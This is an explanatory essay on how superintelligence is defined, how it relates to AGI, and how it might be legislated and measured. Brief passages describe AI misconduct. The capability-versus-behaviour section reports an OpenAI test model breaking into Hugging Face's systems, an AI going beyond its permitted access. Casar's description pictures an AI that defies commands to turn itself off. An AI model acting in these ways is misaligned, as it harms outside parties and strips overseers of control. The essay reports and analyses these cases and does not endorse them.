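# Synthetic superintelligence: its definition, its relation to AGI, and why its capabilities are hard to forecast

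## What the words mean and where they come from

Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. This definition closely follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's and covers any kind of mind, so a genetically enhanced person could in principle qualify. Synthetic superintelligence (SSI) is superintelligence that people or their machines have built. Most writers call it artificial superintelligence (ASI). Current AI systems are better than people at some kinds of mental work and worse at others, so superintelligence in this sense is still hypothetical.

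The abbreviation SSI more commonly refers to Safe Superintelligence Inc. than to synthetic superintelligence, and in the news it almost certainly means the company. Ilya Sutskever, formerly chief scientist of the AI company OpenAI, founded it with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024.

### Fake diamonds and manufactured ones

In his 1985 book *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea*, the philosopher John Haugeland explained "synthetic" by contrasting simulated diamonds, which are fakes, with synthetic diamonds, which are real diamonds made in a factory. Gemmologists make the same distinction. Shigley reports in *identifying lab grown diamonds* that factory-grown stones match natural ones very closely in their chemical and physical properties, while cubic zirconia only looks like diamond.

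Shigley's other example of an imitation is synthetic moissanite, which is both real moissanite and a fake diamond. The word "synthetic" alone therefore can't settle whether a thing is genuine, because that depends on what the thing is supposed to be. A pocket calculator, for example, does real arithmetic but would be a poor imitation of a mathematician.

Rapaport's *Will AI Succeed?* (2022) argues for "synthetic" along Haugeland's lines. "Artificial" suggests an imitation, like a paper flower, and AI researchers are not trying to make an imitation of intelligence. He points out that a computer composing in the style of Bach is writing music, even if the music is bad, not simulating the writing of it. Rapaport would go further and call the field "computational cognition". He prefers "computational" because the field studies whatever part of the mind an algorithm can capture, and "cognition"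 because "intelligence" suggests a high IQ, when perception, memory and language matter just as much.

"Synthetic" adds to "artificial" the claim that the intelligence would be real whatever its origin. That claim can be doubted, because origin matters for some things. The philosopher Daniel Dennett observed that a chemically perfect imitation of Château Latour is still a fake, while any vodka is real vodka no matter who made it. People can argue at length about whether ordinary AI is more like the wine or the vodka, but Bostrom's definition of superintelligence more or less settles the question because it is based on performance. A machine that outdid people at science, engineering, negotiation and nearly everything else would meet the definition, however it was made.

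The term "synthetic superintelligence" leaves open whether the machine is conscious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* sets out the distinction philosophers draw between weak AI, the view that machines can *act* intelligently, and strong AI, the view that such acts can be real intelligence. John Searle, the best-known critic of strong AI, remarked that no one expects a computer simulation of a five-alarm fire to burn the neighbourhood down. Haugeland's use of "synthetic" fits strong AI because it treats machine intelligence as real, but it doesn't follow that an intelligent machine has experiences. Someone who agrees with Searle about minds could still accept that a machine outperforms every human at every task.

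The word "synthetic" also leaves open how the machine works inside, although not everyone has used it that way. *Searle, Subsymbolic Functionalism and Synthetic Intelligence* (Law, 1994) makes the same comparison with rubies but reserves "synthetic intelligence" for artificial neural networks that resemble the brain. John McCarthy, who helped give AI its name, disagreed with tying intelligence to a mechanism. In a draft review of Haugeland's book (1987), he called it "inessential" whether intelligence runs on electronics, brain chemistry or a person shuffling pieces of paper by rules he doesn't understand.

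In *Semantic engines* (1981), Haugeland imagined IBM wiring and programming a robot, and the chemical company DuPont brewing an android from synthetic organic material. He wrote that the IBM project would probably count as AI and the DuPont project probably would not, but warned that this way of putting it can mislead, since the material is not the crucial issue. SSI and ASI could refer to different things only in a case like this. A DuPont android with a vastly superhuman mind would be a synthetic superintelligence, but many people would hesitate to call it an AI. In practice, the literature is about computers, so the two terms refer to the same thing.

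### Synths, ASI and the American "SI"

The full phrase "synthetic superintelligence" is rare in scholarly writing. The closest match is probably in *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper about whether the law could treat artificial systems as persons, but it uses "synths" in its title and plain "superintelligence" in its argument. The paper also contains two definitions a few lines apart: machines that exceed humans "across every domain", and an intellect that does so in "almost all meaningful fields of activity". A system with a single weak spot would meet the second definition but not the first. Such inconsistency is common in this literature.

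The United States government has recently added to the confusion. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which tells federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". A week earlier he had complained to the UN General Assembly that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*. Haugeland had made the same complaint about the adjective, but his replacement describes where the intelligence comes from, while Trump's sounds like a description of how much of it there is.

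The order gives "Super Intelligence" the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in US law, according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*. That meaning is roughly a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that humans define, which includes spam filters. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, described the move as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art.

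The legal effect so far is small. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that the order changes no statute and puts no obligation on private parties. The order did give the president's science adviser until late November to propose a new statutory definition, which only Congress could adopt. Around that deadline, Trump said the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, would soon make the term mandatory, but he did not explain for whom (IBTimes UK, *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat*). "Super intelligence" in a US federal document from late 2026 therefore probably just means AI.

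### From the ultraintelligent machine to superintelligence

The idea is much older than any of these labels. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good published an essay about the "ultraintelligent machine", one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good's term has died out, but his definition is still used. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024), for instance, quotes it to define superintelligence, with "[a superintelligent]" in place of Good's own word. The definition is very demanding, since the machine must far surpass *any* person in *all* intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, and Good argued from this that there would be an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines.

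Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction novelist, predicted in a 1993 essay that within thirty years, by 2023, people would have the means to "create superhuman intelligence". The essay popularized the term "singularity", which refers to a moment in history rather than a kind of mind. Vinge thought the old ways of foreseeing the future would stop working after that moment. His routes to superhuman intelligence included biological improvement of the human brain and close links between people and machines, as well as computers, which is one reason an adjective such as "synthetic" is useful for specifying which kind is meant.

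Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. He meant AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and that could take a human's place in essentially any industrial or military operation. The phrase did not catch on. Around 2002, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was looking for a title for a book about machines with broad abilities, rather than programs that do one thing. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence", apparently without knowing of Gubrud's paper, and Goertzel's book spread the term. AGI now usually means AI that performs at roughly human level across most cognitive tasks, whereas Gubrud's definition also included systems that surpass the brain.

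In a 1998 paper, Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". His 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the source of the definition most people now cite, defines it as any intellect, biological or not, that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The 2014 definition is looser than Good's in nearly every respect. It covers any kind of intellect rather than only machines, requires superiority in "virtually all" domains rather than all, and uses "humans" as the standard, without specifying which ones, rather than the cleverest man alive.

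Some recent definitions have moved back toward Good's. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, has a petition to halt the development of superintelligence. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* quotes its definition of superintelligence as AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This definition again compares AI with all humans, though "essentially" allows for a few exceptions.

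### Intelligence, capability, behaviour and power

All these definitions describe how well a mind performs. Public debate tends to be about what such a mind would do, or what it could do to us, and these are separate questions. In 2026, for example, an AI model that OpenAI was testing went rogue, in CBS News' phrase, and hacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models.

*Capability* is what a system can do under stated conditions of time, tools and effort. The model was able to get into Hugging Face's systems with the software and network connection it had. Testers could in principle have measured that ability beforehand on a mock-up, without harming anyone. *Behaviour* is what a system tends to do when it has the chance. Another model with the same skill and opportunity might have left the company alone.

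*Power* is how much a system can change in the world. It depends heavily on what the system has access to and who is trying to stop it. Moving the same model to a computer with no connection to anything would leave its hacking skill unchanged but reduce its power to almost nothing. *Intelligence*, the vaguest of these words, is roughly how good a system is at working things out across many kinds of problem, including unfamiliar ones. A single break-in is weak evidence of intelligence, because a system can be very good at hacking and useless at planning a clinical trial.

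Lawmakers have reason to care more about an AI's power than its intelligence, and their drafting reflects this. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which members of the US Congress introduced in September 2026 and which has not become law, defines artificial superintelligence in two parts. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, an AI qualifies if it outdoes human thinking in most fields *or* if it can act in ways that could wipe out humanity or strip it of power. Under the second part, a program that could design a pandemic virus and do nothing else might qualify. That may well be sensible in a law meant to prevent catastrophes, but as an account of what superintelligence is, the definition combines two different things.

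Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today*, a blog post from March 2026, conflates them in another way. The post concedes that AI is "jagged", meaning superhuman at some tasks and subhuman at others, but argues that this hardly matters, because humans took over the planet despite having worse short-term memories than chimpanzees. The comparison does show that dominance doesn't require being better at everything. But the post also says that before today's AI could defeat humanity, it would still need permanent autonomy with long-term memory, highly capable robots, and full automation of the chain that produces AI. Apart from the memory, these are mostly things a system is given or acquires, and they affect its power. The post makes a case that a jagged AI could become dangerous without ever becoming a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, which is a different claim from the one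 in its title.

The terms alone leave three questions open. The first is how far above people a system must be to count as superintelligence, at how many things, and above which people. Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT, told CBS News that a cluster of AIs smarter than all eight billion humans together "would certainly count", and few would disagree, but the hard cases are far less capable systems. The second is how superintelligence relates to AGI. Some people treat AGI as a form of superintelligence, and Hector Zenil of King's College London, whose team designed a test for superintelligence, sees "no clear boundaries" between them, as he said in Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026). The third is what anyone can know about such a system beforehand, since nobody has yet observed one and forecasters are, by definition, less capable than it would be.

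## What a definition of superintelligence has to fix

Calling a machine superintelligent compares it with people, so a usable definition has to specify whom the system must outperform, at which tasks, by what margin, and with how much time and what tools on each side. Most definitions specify only one or two of these, so two people can agree on the wording and still disagree about whether a particular machine meets it.

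A definition of superintelligence has to specify whom the system must outperform. Translating Portuguese better than the average adult is easy, because the average adult doesn't speak it. It is harder to outperform the average professional translator, the best translator alive, or a publishing house that employs fifty translators. The definition also has to address breadth, because nobody is an expert in everything. A system that matched but did not beat a good specialist in every field would have a wider range of expertise than any person has ever had. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) accept in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that this would arguably be a form of superintelligence too.

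A definition of superintelligence has to specify which tasks count, because some weaknesses matter more than others. "Virtually all domains" allows exceptions but doesn't specify which. A system that can't keep a plan going for six months lacks much of what makes people effective, which is a far more serious gap than being unable to solve cryptic crosswords. Counting domains doesn't solve the problem, since mathematics could be listed as one domain or sixty.

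Margins pose a different problem because many tasks have a ceiling. No machine can greatly exceed a good human speller, because a good speller makes almost no mistakes, and two careful players of noughts and crosses will always draw. On such tasks, a large margin can only mean doing the same thing faster or more cheaply. "Greatly exceeds" makes more sense for work that leaves much room for improvement on human performance, such as research or strategy.

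Time and tools are the details that definitions most often leave out. One feat that Genewein and colleagues list is the use of AI to translate Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another. The job covered about 500,000 lines of code and took less than two weeks. A competent team of programmers could surely have done it eventually, so whether the AI did something superhuman depends on how much time the definition allows.

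### Four definitions side by side

Bostrom's 2014 definition is the usual starting point. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a more graded scheme in *Levels of AGI* (2024), which rates performance and generality separately. The performance levels rise through the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults to "superhuman", the top level, which requires outperforming everybody. They reserve the term ASI for a system that is superhuman across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

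The Statement on Superintelligence, the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 petition, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". Its definition requires an AI to outperform "all humans". That could mean each person individually or everyone working together, and these are very different standards.

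Genewein and colleagues give by far the most specific definition. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years, with the technology and textbooks of 2010. A superintelligence must reliably outperform this group in a tenth of the time or less. With 20,000 experts, that means beating 200,000 person-years of work in about a year. The humans may also organise themselves in the best possible way, so if one gifted novelist would write a better book than any committee, the superintelligence has to beat the novelist.

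| | Bostrom | Morris and colleagues, top level | Statement on Superintelligence | Genewein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with | "Humans", not specified further | Every individual human | All humans, singly or together | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts, or the best individual where that is better |
| Tasks | Virtually all domains of interest | A wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Virtually all tasks and domains of human activity |
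| Margin | Great | Any | Significant | Reliably better, and at least ten times faster |
| Time and tools | Not stated | Use of tools left open | Not stated | Ten years and 2010 technology for the humans, about one year for the machine |
| AlphaFold | No | No, but top marks as a narrow system | No | No |
| A frontier model of late 2026 | Not yet, but close if "humans" means ordinary people | Arguable | No | No |

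AlphaFold is Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. No human can do this by looking at the sequence. By 2022 AlphaFold had predicted around 200 million structures, while biologists had determined fewer than 200,000 by experiment in the previous half-century. Its speed and its margin over humans would satisfy almost any definition of superintelligence, but it does only one thing. Genewein and colleagues name it as an example of what their definition excludes, and Morris and colleagues put it at their top performance level, but in the column for narrow systems. If a definition doesn't require generality, AlphaFold qualifies, and superintelligence has already existed for some years.

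Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, are harder to classify. When OpenAI released its Astra model in September 2026, company president Greg Brockman said it might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He didn't call it a superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues describe current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough even for AGI.

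Whether a current model counts as superintelligent under Bostrom's definition depends on whom it is compared with, which he left unspecified. It easily outperforms an ordinary adult in most academic subjects and a good deal of office work, but often does worse than the best specialist in each field. Under the scheme of Morris and colleagues, the answer depends on how many tasks make "a wide range", because frontier models already do quite a few things better than anyone alive.

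The system as a whole clearly falls short of the DeepMind bar, the highest of the four, but AI may already have cleared it on a handful of mathematical problems. AI systems have proved that a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", meaning that a solution becomes infinite in a finite time. They have also proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups. Specialists had long been stuck on these problems, even with better tools than those of 2010. The comparison is loose, because there were never tens of thousands of specialists working on them in concert.

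### Fast minds, many minds and better minds

Bostrom describes three forms that superintelligence could take, and each wins the comparison with people in a different way.

A *speed superintelligence* can do everything a human intellect can do, only much faster. His example is a brain emulation, a detailed software copy of a human brain, running on fast hardware. At ten thousand times human speed, it could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do about a thousand years of thinking in one working day. Physical processes would not speed up, though. To the emulation running at ten thousand times human speed, a teacup's half-second fall to the floor would seem to last over an hour, and a cell culture that needs a week would still need a week. The advantage is therefore enormous in mathematics but much smaller in any science that has to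 wait for experiments.

A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects organised so well that the whole far outperforms any existing cognitive system across many general domains. Bostrom asks readers to imagine a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If one person in every ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, about 700,000 of them would be alive there at once. Bostrom's 1998 paper explicitly excluded companies and the scientific community from its definition of superintelligence, partly because nobody can have a conversation with the scientific community. His 2014 book allows a collective to qualify, but existing ones fall well short.

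A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. This form is the hardest to define, and Bostrom explains it mostly by comparison with other animals. A chimpanzee with ten thousand years to think would not arrive at calculus, and neither would ten thousand chimpanzees. A mind that surpassed ours as ours surpasses a chimpanzee's could solve problems that no amount of human effort would. Bostrom thinks any of the three forms could eventually build the other two, so the differences between them might not last long.

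This affects how to read the DeepMind definition, because person-years measure how many workers there are and how fast they work. Suppose engineers had a program exactly as good as a human expert. They could run 20,000 copies of it at ten times human speed, and in one year the copies would put in the same 200,000 person-years as the imaginary research field. A somewhat larger or better-organised group of copies might pass the test even if none of them had a thought that a human expert could not have had. Genewein and colleagues seem comfortable with this. They say one superintelligence may consist of millions of instances working in parallel, and that they set the bar at large groups to avoid arguments about where an individual ends and a collective begins.

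The distinction between one mind and many is less clear for software than for people. An engineer can copy a program together with everything it has learned, pause the copy for a year and then restart it. Copies can also share what they learn far faster than people can teach one another. No company could hire 20,000 human experts with identical training and perfect recall of each other's work.

### A bar that rises with people's tools

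All four definitions measure machines against people, and people become more capable as their tools improve. A chemist with a laptop and a search engine can do things that a chemist in 1950 could not, although both have the same kind of brain. If people may use whatever tools exist, the standard for superintelligence rises every year. Genewein and colleagues take this to an absurd extreme, in which humans could match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and then asking it to do the task, so no machine could ever count as exceeding them.

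This is why the experts in the DeepMind definition are limited to the technology of 2010. According to the report, even tens of thousands of people with that technology could not build a superintelligence within their ten years. The restriction is imperfect, though. In the decade after 2010, researchers went from fairly weak neural networks to AlphaFold. By the end of it they had faster chips, which the hypothetical experts may not be allowed to invent. But if they are, a group assigned the problem of protein structure might well build something like AlphaFold, and it is unclear whether the machine would then be competing against people or against their software.

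A fixed date also has a drawback. A machine in 2035 could satisfy the definition by outperforming every research field of 2010, even if people with the tools of 2035 were still keeping up with it.

Genewein and colleagues consider an alternative that avoids dates, which they call "human obsolescence". By this test, a system is a superintelligence if it performs virtually the same alone as it does working with a large group of humans. Twenty years ago, a strong chess player with a chess program could beat the same program playing alone, because the player caught things the program missed. Chess programs have since improved so much that a human partner adds next to nothing and may well get in the way. They are still not superintelligent, because the test would have to come out this way for nearly everything.

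They reject the test for two reasons. It may set the bar much higher, because people working with AI could still add something long after AI had overtaken any unaided research field. Their main worry is that the word "obsolescence" is misleading. Even if people could add no cognitive work, someone would still have to want the results, and humans would still be the ones using the system for things they find worthwhile. This is a good objection to the name but a weaker one to the test, which measures only whether adding people improves performance, not whether people matter. As a standard for the far end of the scale, the test seems better than a comparison with 2010. It would also be easier to run, since that comparison would require hiring 20,000 experts to work for a decade without newer technology.

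### Definitions in law

Some legislators now want to put the word "superintelligence" in a criminal statute, where vagueness would do more harm than it does in a philosophy book. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

The US government already has an official definition of "Super Intelligence", but it involves no comparison with humans. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reproduces the executive order of 29 September 2026 in full. Section 1 praises "today's frontier systems" for doing much more than imitating pieces of human intelligence, and presents the new name as a recognition of what they can do. But Section 3 uses the existing definition of AI in the U.S. Code's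 *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*, which sets neither a human benchmark nor a margin by which a system must exceed it. AlphaFold and frontier models both meet this definition, and software that recommends films most likely does too.

The president's science adviser had to propose a new definition by 28 November that reflected the capabilities praised in section 1 of the order. This suggests a narrower definition than the statutory definition of AI, since a film recommender does not have those capabilities. The proposal also had to assess whether the new definition should replace the statutory one. Arnold & Porter warns that a broader or narrower definition, if adopted by Congress, could change which products fall under the laws that rely on the current one. No proposed text seems to have become public by early December, and the order does not specify whether it will.

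Trump's plan for the Securities and Exchange Commission to make the term mandatory doesn't define it either. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) notes that the agency could use guidance and reviews of filings to pressure listed companies, but that a binding rule would probably need a formal rulemaking and could face a free-speech challenge. If such a rule took effect with the current meaning, the term would cover even spam filters in companies' disclosures to investors.

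The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act compares AI with people, but its sponsors have described the comparison differently at different times. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", as well as systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. Their press release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". A system that merely equals people over a broad range of work is an AGI by most accounts, so the early wording would have banned AGI as superintelligence. The later wording is closer to Bostrom's, but it lacks his "greatly" and still leaves open which humans AI is to be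 compared with. If they are ordinary adults, a prosecutor could make a serious case against a model that is already on sale.

Both versions also cover any AI capable of disempowering humanity, a criterion that, as the previous section explained, has more to do with power than with intelligence. Casar's own description moves further from intelligence by including how the system behaves. In an interview in WYSO's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026), he called superintelligent AI a kind of "superweapon" that is smarter than humans, impossible to control and able to defy commands to turn itself off. A machine that outperformed everyone at everything but shut down whenever asked would not fit this description, although it would fall under his bill.

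An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025, uses the same elements differently. According to Legisletter's summary, *S. 2938*, the bill's definition of superintelligence combines the ability to operate autonomously for long periods, cognitive performance that matches or exceeds people's in most domains, and the potential to modify itself. The Sanders and Casar bill instead treats self-modification as a warning sign of superintelligence.

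These warning signs are the most contentious part of the Act. The bill defines a "precursor" as any trait that might lead to superintelligence, and it lists six. They include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also mentions a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify its own functions. The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of the six.

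Del Schlangen argues in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that this definition covers systems already in use. As evidence, he cites the sponsors' own press release, which says that current models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list. He also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice an earlier rate, mostly because AI was being used in research. He concedes that people could argue about whether this counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

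The sponsors do not appear to have answered Schlangen directly. The closest thing to a reply came two months before his article, when Casar spoke warmly of medical breakthroughs and told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems. That is compatible with Schlangen's point, since a ban on every frontier model would still leave most AI unaffected. Casar also said in the press release that the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities such as AI developing new AI in place of humans, which suggests he thinks this has already started. Schlangen is probably right about what the text covers, but the sponsors may not regard that as a mistake.

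The list could even cover AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its predictions are useful to people who design medicines and, in principle, to people who design toxins, so a strict reading of the weapons clause might include it. AlphaFold would then be illegal as a precursor to superintelligence, even though it is nowhere near superintelligent under any of the four definitions above. Such a list still has an advantage for legislators, because testers can check whether a model is able to break into a computer, but nobody has an agreed way to check whether it exceeds human performance across most domains.

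### "Personal" and "humanist" superintelligence

Companies have less reason than legislators to be precise. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, published a letter promising everyone "personal superintelligence", an assistant that knows its users well and helps them pursue their own goals. He contrasted it with centrally directed systems that would automate all valuable work. The letter covers who would control the technology and what they would use it for, but not how capable the assistant would have to be, so Meta could claim success at almost any point.

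Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote in November 2025 that his company would pursue "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that stays within limits and always serves people. Like Casar's superweapon, this partly describes how the AI behaves, though Casar has the opposite behaviour in mind. Suleyman also expects much of it to be specialised, and one of his main examples is "medical superintelligence", which would diagnose illness and plan treatment at least as well as the best experts. Such a system could be extremely valuable, but Bostrom's and Google DeepMind's standards would class it as a specialised system, like AlphaFold.

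## Putting human-level and superhuman AI on one scale

Calling one system more intelligent than another assumes that intelligence can be ordered, as height can. Intelligence may be more like athletic ability, which has many parts, and somebody has to decide how much each part counts. When athletics officials replaced the decathlon's points tables in the mid-1980s, Daley Thompson's performance at the 1984 Olympics moved ahead of Jürgen Hingsen's world record.

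A scale that runs from people up to superintelligence also needs a rule for turning performance into points. The best attempt to derive one from mathematics, rather than from opinions about which skills matter, is probably the score in Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Shane Legg suggested the name AGI, and Marcus Hutter is a computer scientist who had already worked out what an ideal agent would look like.

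### The universal intelligence score

Legg and Hutter start by informally defining intelligence as a measure of "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". IQ would not suit their purpose because it ranks a person within a group of people, and a machine could fall far outside that group's range.

An *agent* here is anything that chooses actions, whether a program or a person pushing buttons. An *environment* responds to each action with an observation and a reward, which is a number measuring how well the agent is doing. One of their examples is a game in which the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best plan is to guess "one" every time. If they are biased, a good agent will eventually notice and change its guess. Nearly any task can be described this way, from playing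 chess to running a hospital.

The universal intelligence score is an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks weighted more:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its score.
- μ is one environment. The sign Σ means adding up over every environment whose behaviour a computer program could generate, chance events included, and whose rewards never total more than 1.
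- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

Kolmogorov complexity is easiest to see with strings of digits. A string of a trillion zeros has very low complexity because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A string of a trillion random digits almost certainly has no description much shorter than the string itself. Similarly, the coin game needs only a few lines of code, while a realistic stock market would need a great many.

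The weights build Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, into the score. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. Legg and Hutter give a fourth-degree polynomial that fits those four numbers equally well and continues with 58, but 58 would be wrong on an intelligence test. They want an agent that bets on the simpler pattern to do well on average.

A high score requires doing well across many environments. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, scores very low because chess is a single environment with a small weight. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher. Legg and Hutter did not know how humans would score. They thought people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses.

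### AIXI, the top of the scale

AIXI, an agent Hutter had defined in 2000, has the highest possible score. It starts by treating every computable environment as a possible description of its world, weighted as in the score. As observations come in, it raises the probability of the environments that predicted them and lowers the rest. Before each action it works through every possible future and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

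No agent has a higher weighted average than AIXI, though an agent that happens to have the right answer for one environment built in will beat it there. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI is a way of learning, so it should be compared with the method engineers used to train a language model, not with the finished model. The finished model can fairly be compared with AIXI after AIXI has seen the same training data.

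Nobody can compute the score or build AIXI, however fast computers become. Finding the shortest program for something means ruling out all the shorter ones, some of which run forever without producing anything. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify which ones do. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that no program can even keep revising a guess at AIXI's next action and be sure of eventually settling on the right one. One obstacle is that two actions may be exactly equally good, and confirming a tie can take forever.

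Such guessing can reach an agent that falls short of AIXI by some tiny chosen amount, although nobody could tell when the guesses had settled. The known brute-force approximations are also impractical because, according to Genewein and colleagues, they need very rapidly growing computing power for steady gains in intelligence.

### A ranking that flips

The definition of Kolmogorov complexity doesn't specify the language in which the shortest program is written. Legg and Hutter settle this by choosing a *reference machine*, a computer that can run any program, given suitable instructions. Any such machine can imitate any other with the help of a translation program, so switching machines changes the complexity by at most a fixed number of bits. A few hundred extra bits hardly matter for a file of a billion bits. But the score uses complexity as an exponent, so a difference of ten bits changes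 a weight by a factor of about a thousand.

Suppose only three environments existed, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits. Agent A is excellent in the first and poor in the other two. Agent B is fair in the first two and excellent in the third. A different reference machine could swap the complexities of the first and third environments.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | A's score | B's score |
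|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | | |
| Reward for B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | | |
| Weights at 1, 2 and 3 bits | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.5125 | 0.4625 |
| Weights at 3, 2 and 1 bits | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.2125 | 0.6125 |

A scores 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.0125 = 0.5125 on the original machine, slightly more than B, but on the new machine B scores nearly three times as much as A. Both agents behave as before, and no environment's complexity has changed by more than two bits.

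Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that rankings could depend on the reference machine, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove that it can be very large, even for AIXI. They take an AIXI built for an ordinary reference machine and construct another machine that gives almost all the weight to a single environment. This environment never gives any reward if the agent starts with the action that AIXI would choose, and always gives the maximum if it starts with any other. On the new machine, AIXI's score drops to nearly zero, while agents that start differently score close to 1. Leike and Hutter also prove that for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, there is a reference machine that puts its score very close to the maximum.

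The choice of machine affects how AIXI behaves as well as how it scores. Leike and Hutter describe a "dogmatic" machine, whose weights make AIXI nearly certain that any departure from some fixed routine leads to zero reward forever. AIXI then follows the routine as long as it yields more than negligible reward. Because it never tries anything else, it never learns that this belief is false.

Pure prediction doesn't have this problem. A predictor sees what comes next whether its guess was right or wrong, so a bad choice of machine adds only a limited number of mistakes. For agents, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports that added exploration can ease the difficulty. Exploration improves the agent, but the ranking still depends on the machine.

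Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a "natural" machine that would rule out contrived ones, though Leike and Hutter agree that their own examples are unnatural. In the most ambitious attempt, Markus Müller looked at how easily machines can imitate one another, hoping that some would stand out as simplest, but the calculation had no solution. Another idea is to accept only machines that need a short translation program to imitate some standard machine, but somebody would have to choose the standard, and the rule might not exclude much. For example, a dogmatic machine that keeps AIXI to its routine until the expected reward falls below about 0.001 can run an ordinary machine's programs with only ten extra bits.

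People could agree on a machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes a "Schelling point", a choice that people converge on because they expect others to do the same. The proposal concerns prediction, where it seems quite sensible. For ranking agents, an agreed machine would make results comparable, as an official decathlon scoring table does, but the agreement wouldn't show that the machine is the right one.

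There is some evidence that ordinary choices of machine give unsurprising results. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) built a practical version of the score. They generated random programs in a language with eight basic symbols, used them as environments, and tested six kinds of agent. In the longest runs, the agents finished in the expected order, from one that acted at random at the bottom to an approximation of AIXI at the top. Small changes to the machine made no real difference. In shorter runs, the approximation of AIXI no longer came first, because it learns slowly. Legg and Veness describe these results as a single data point in favour of the score, which seems fair.

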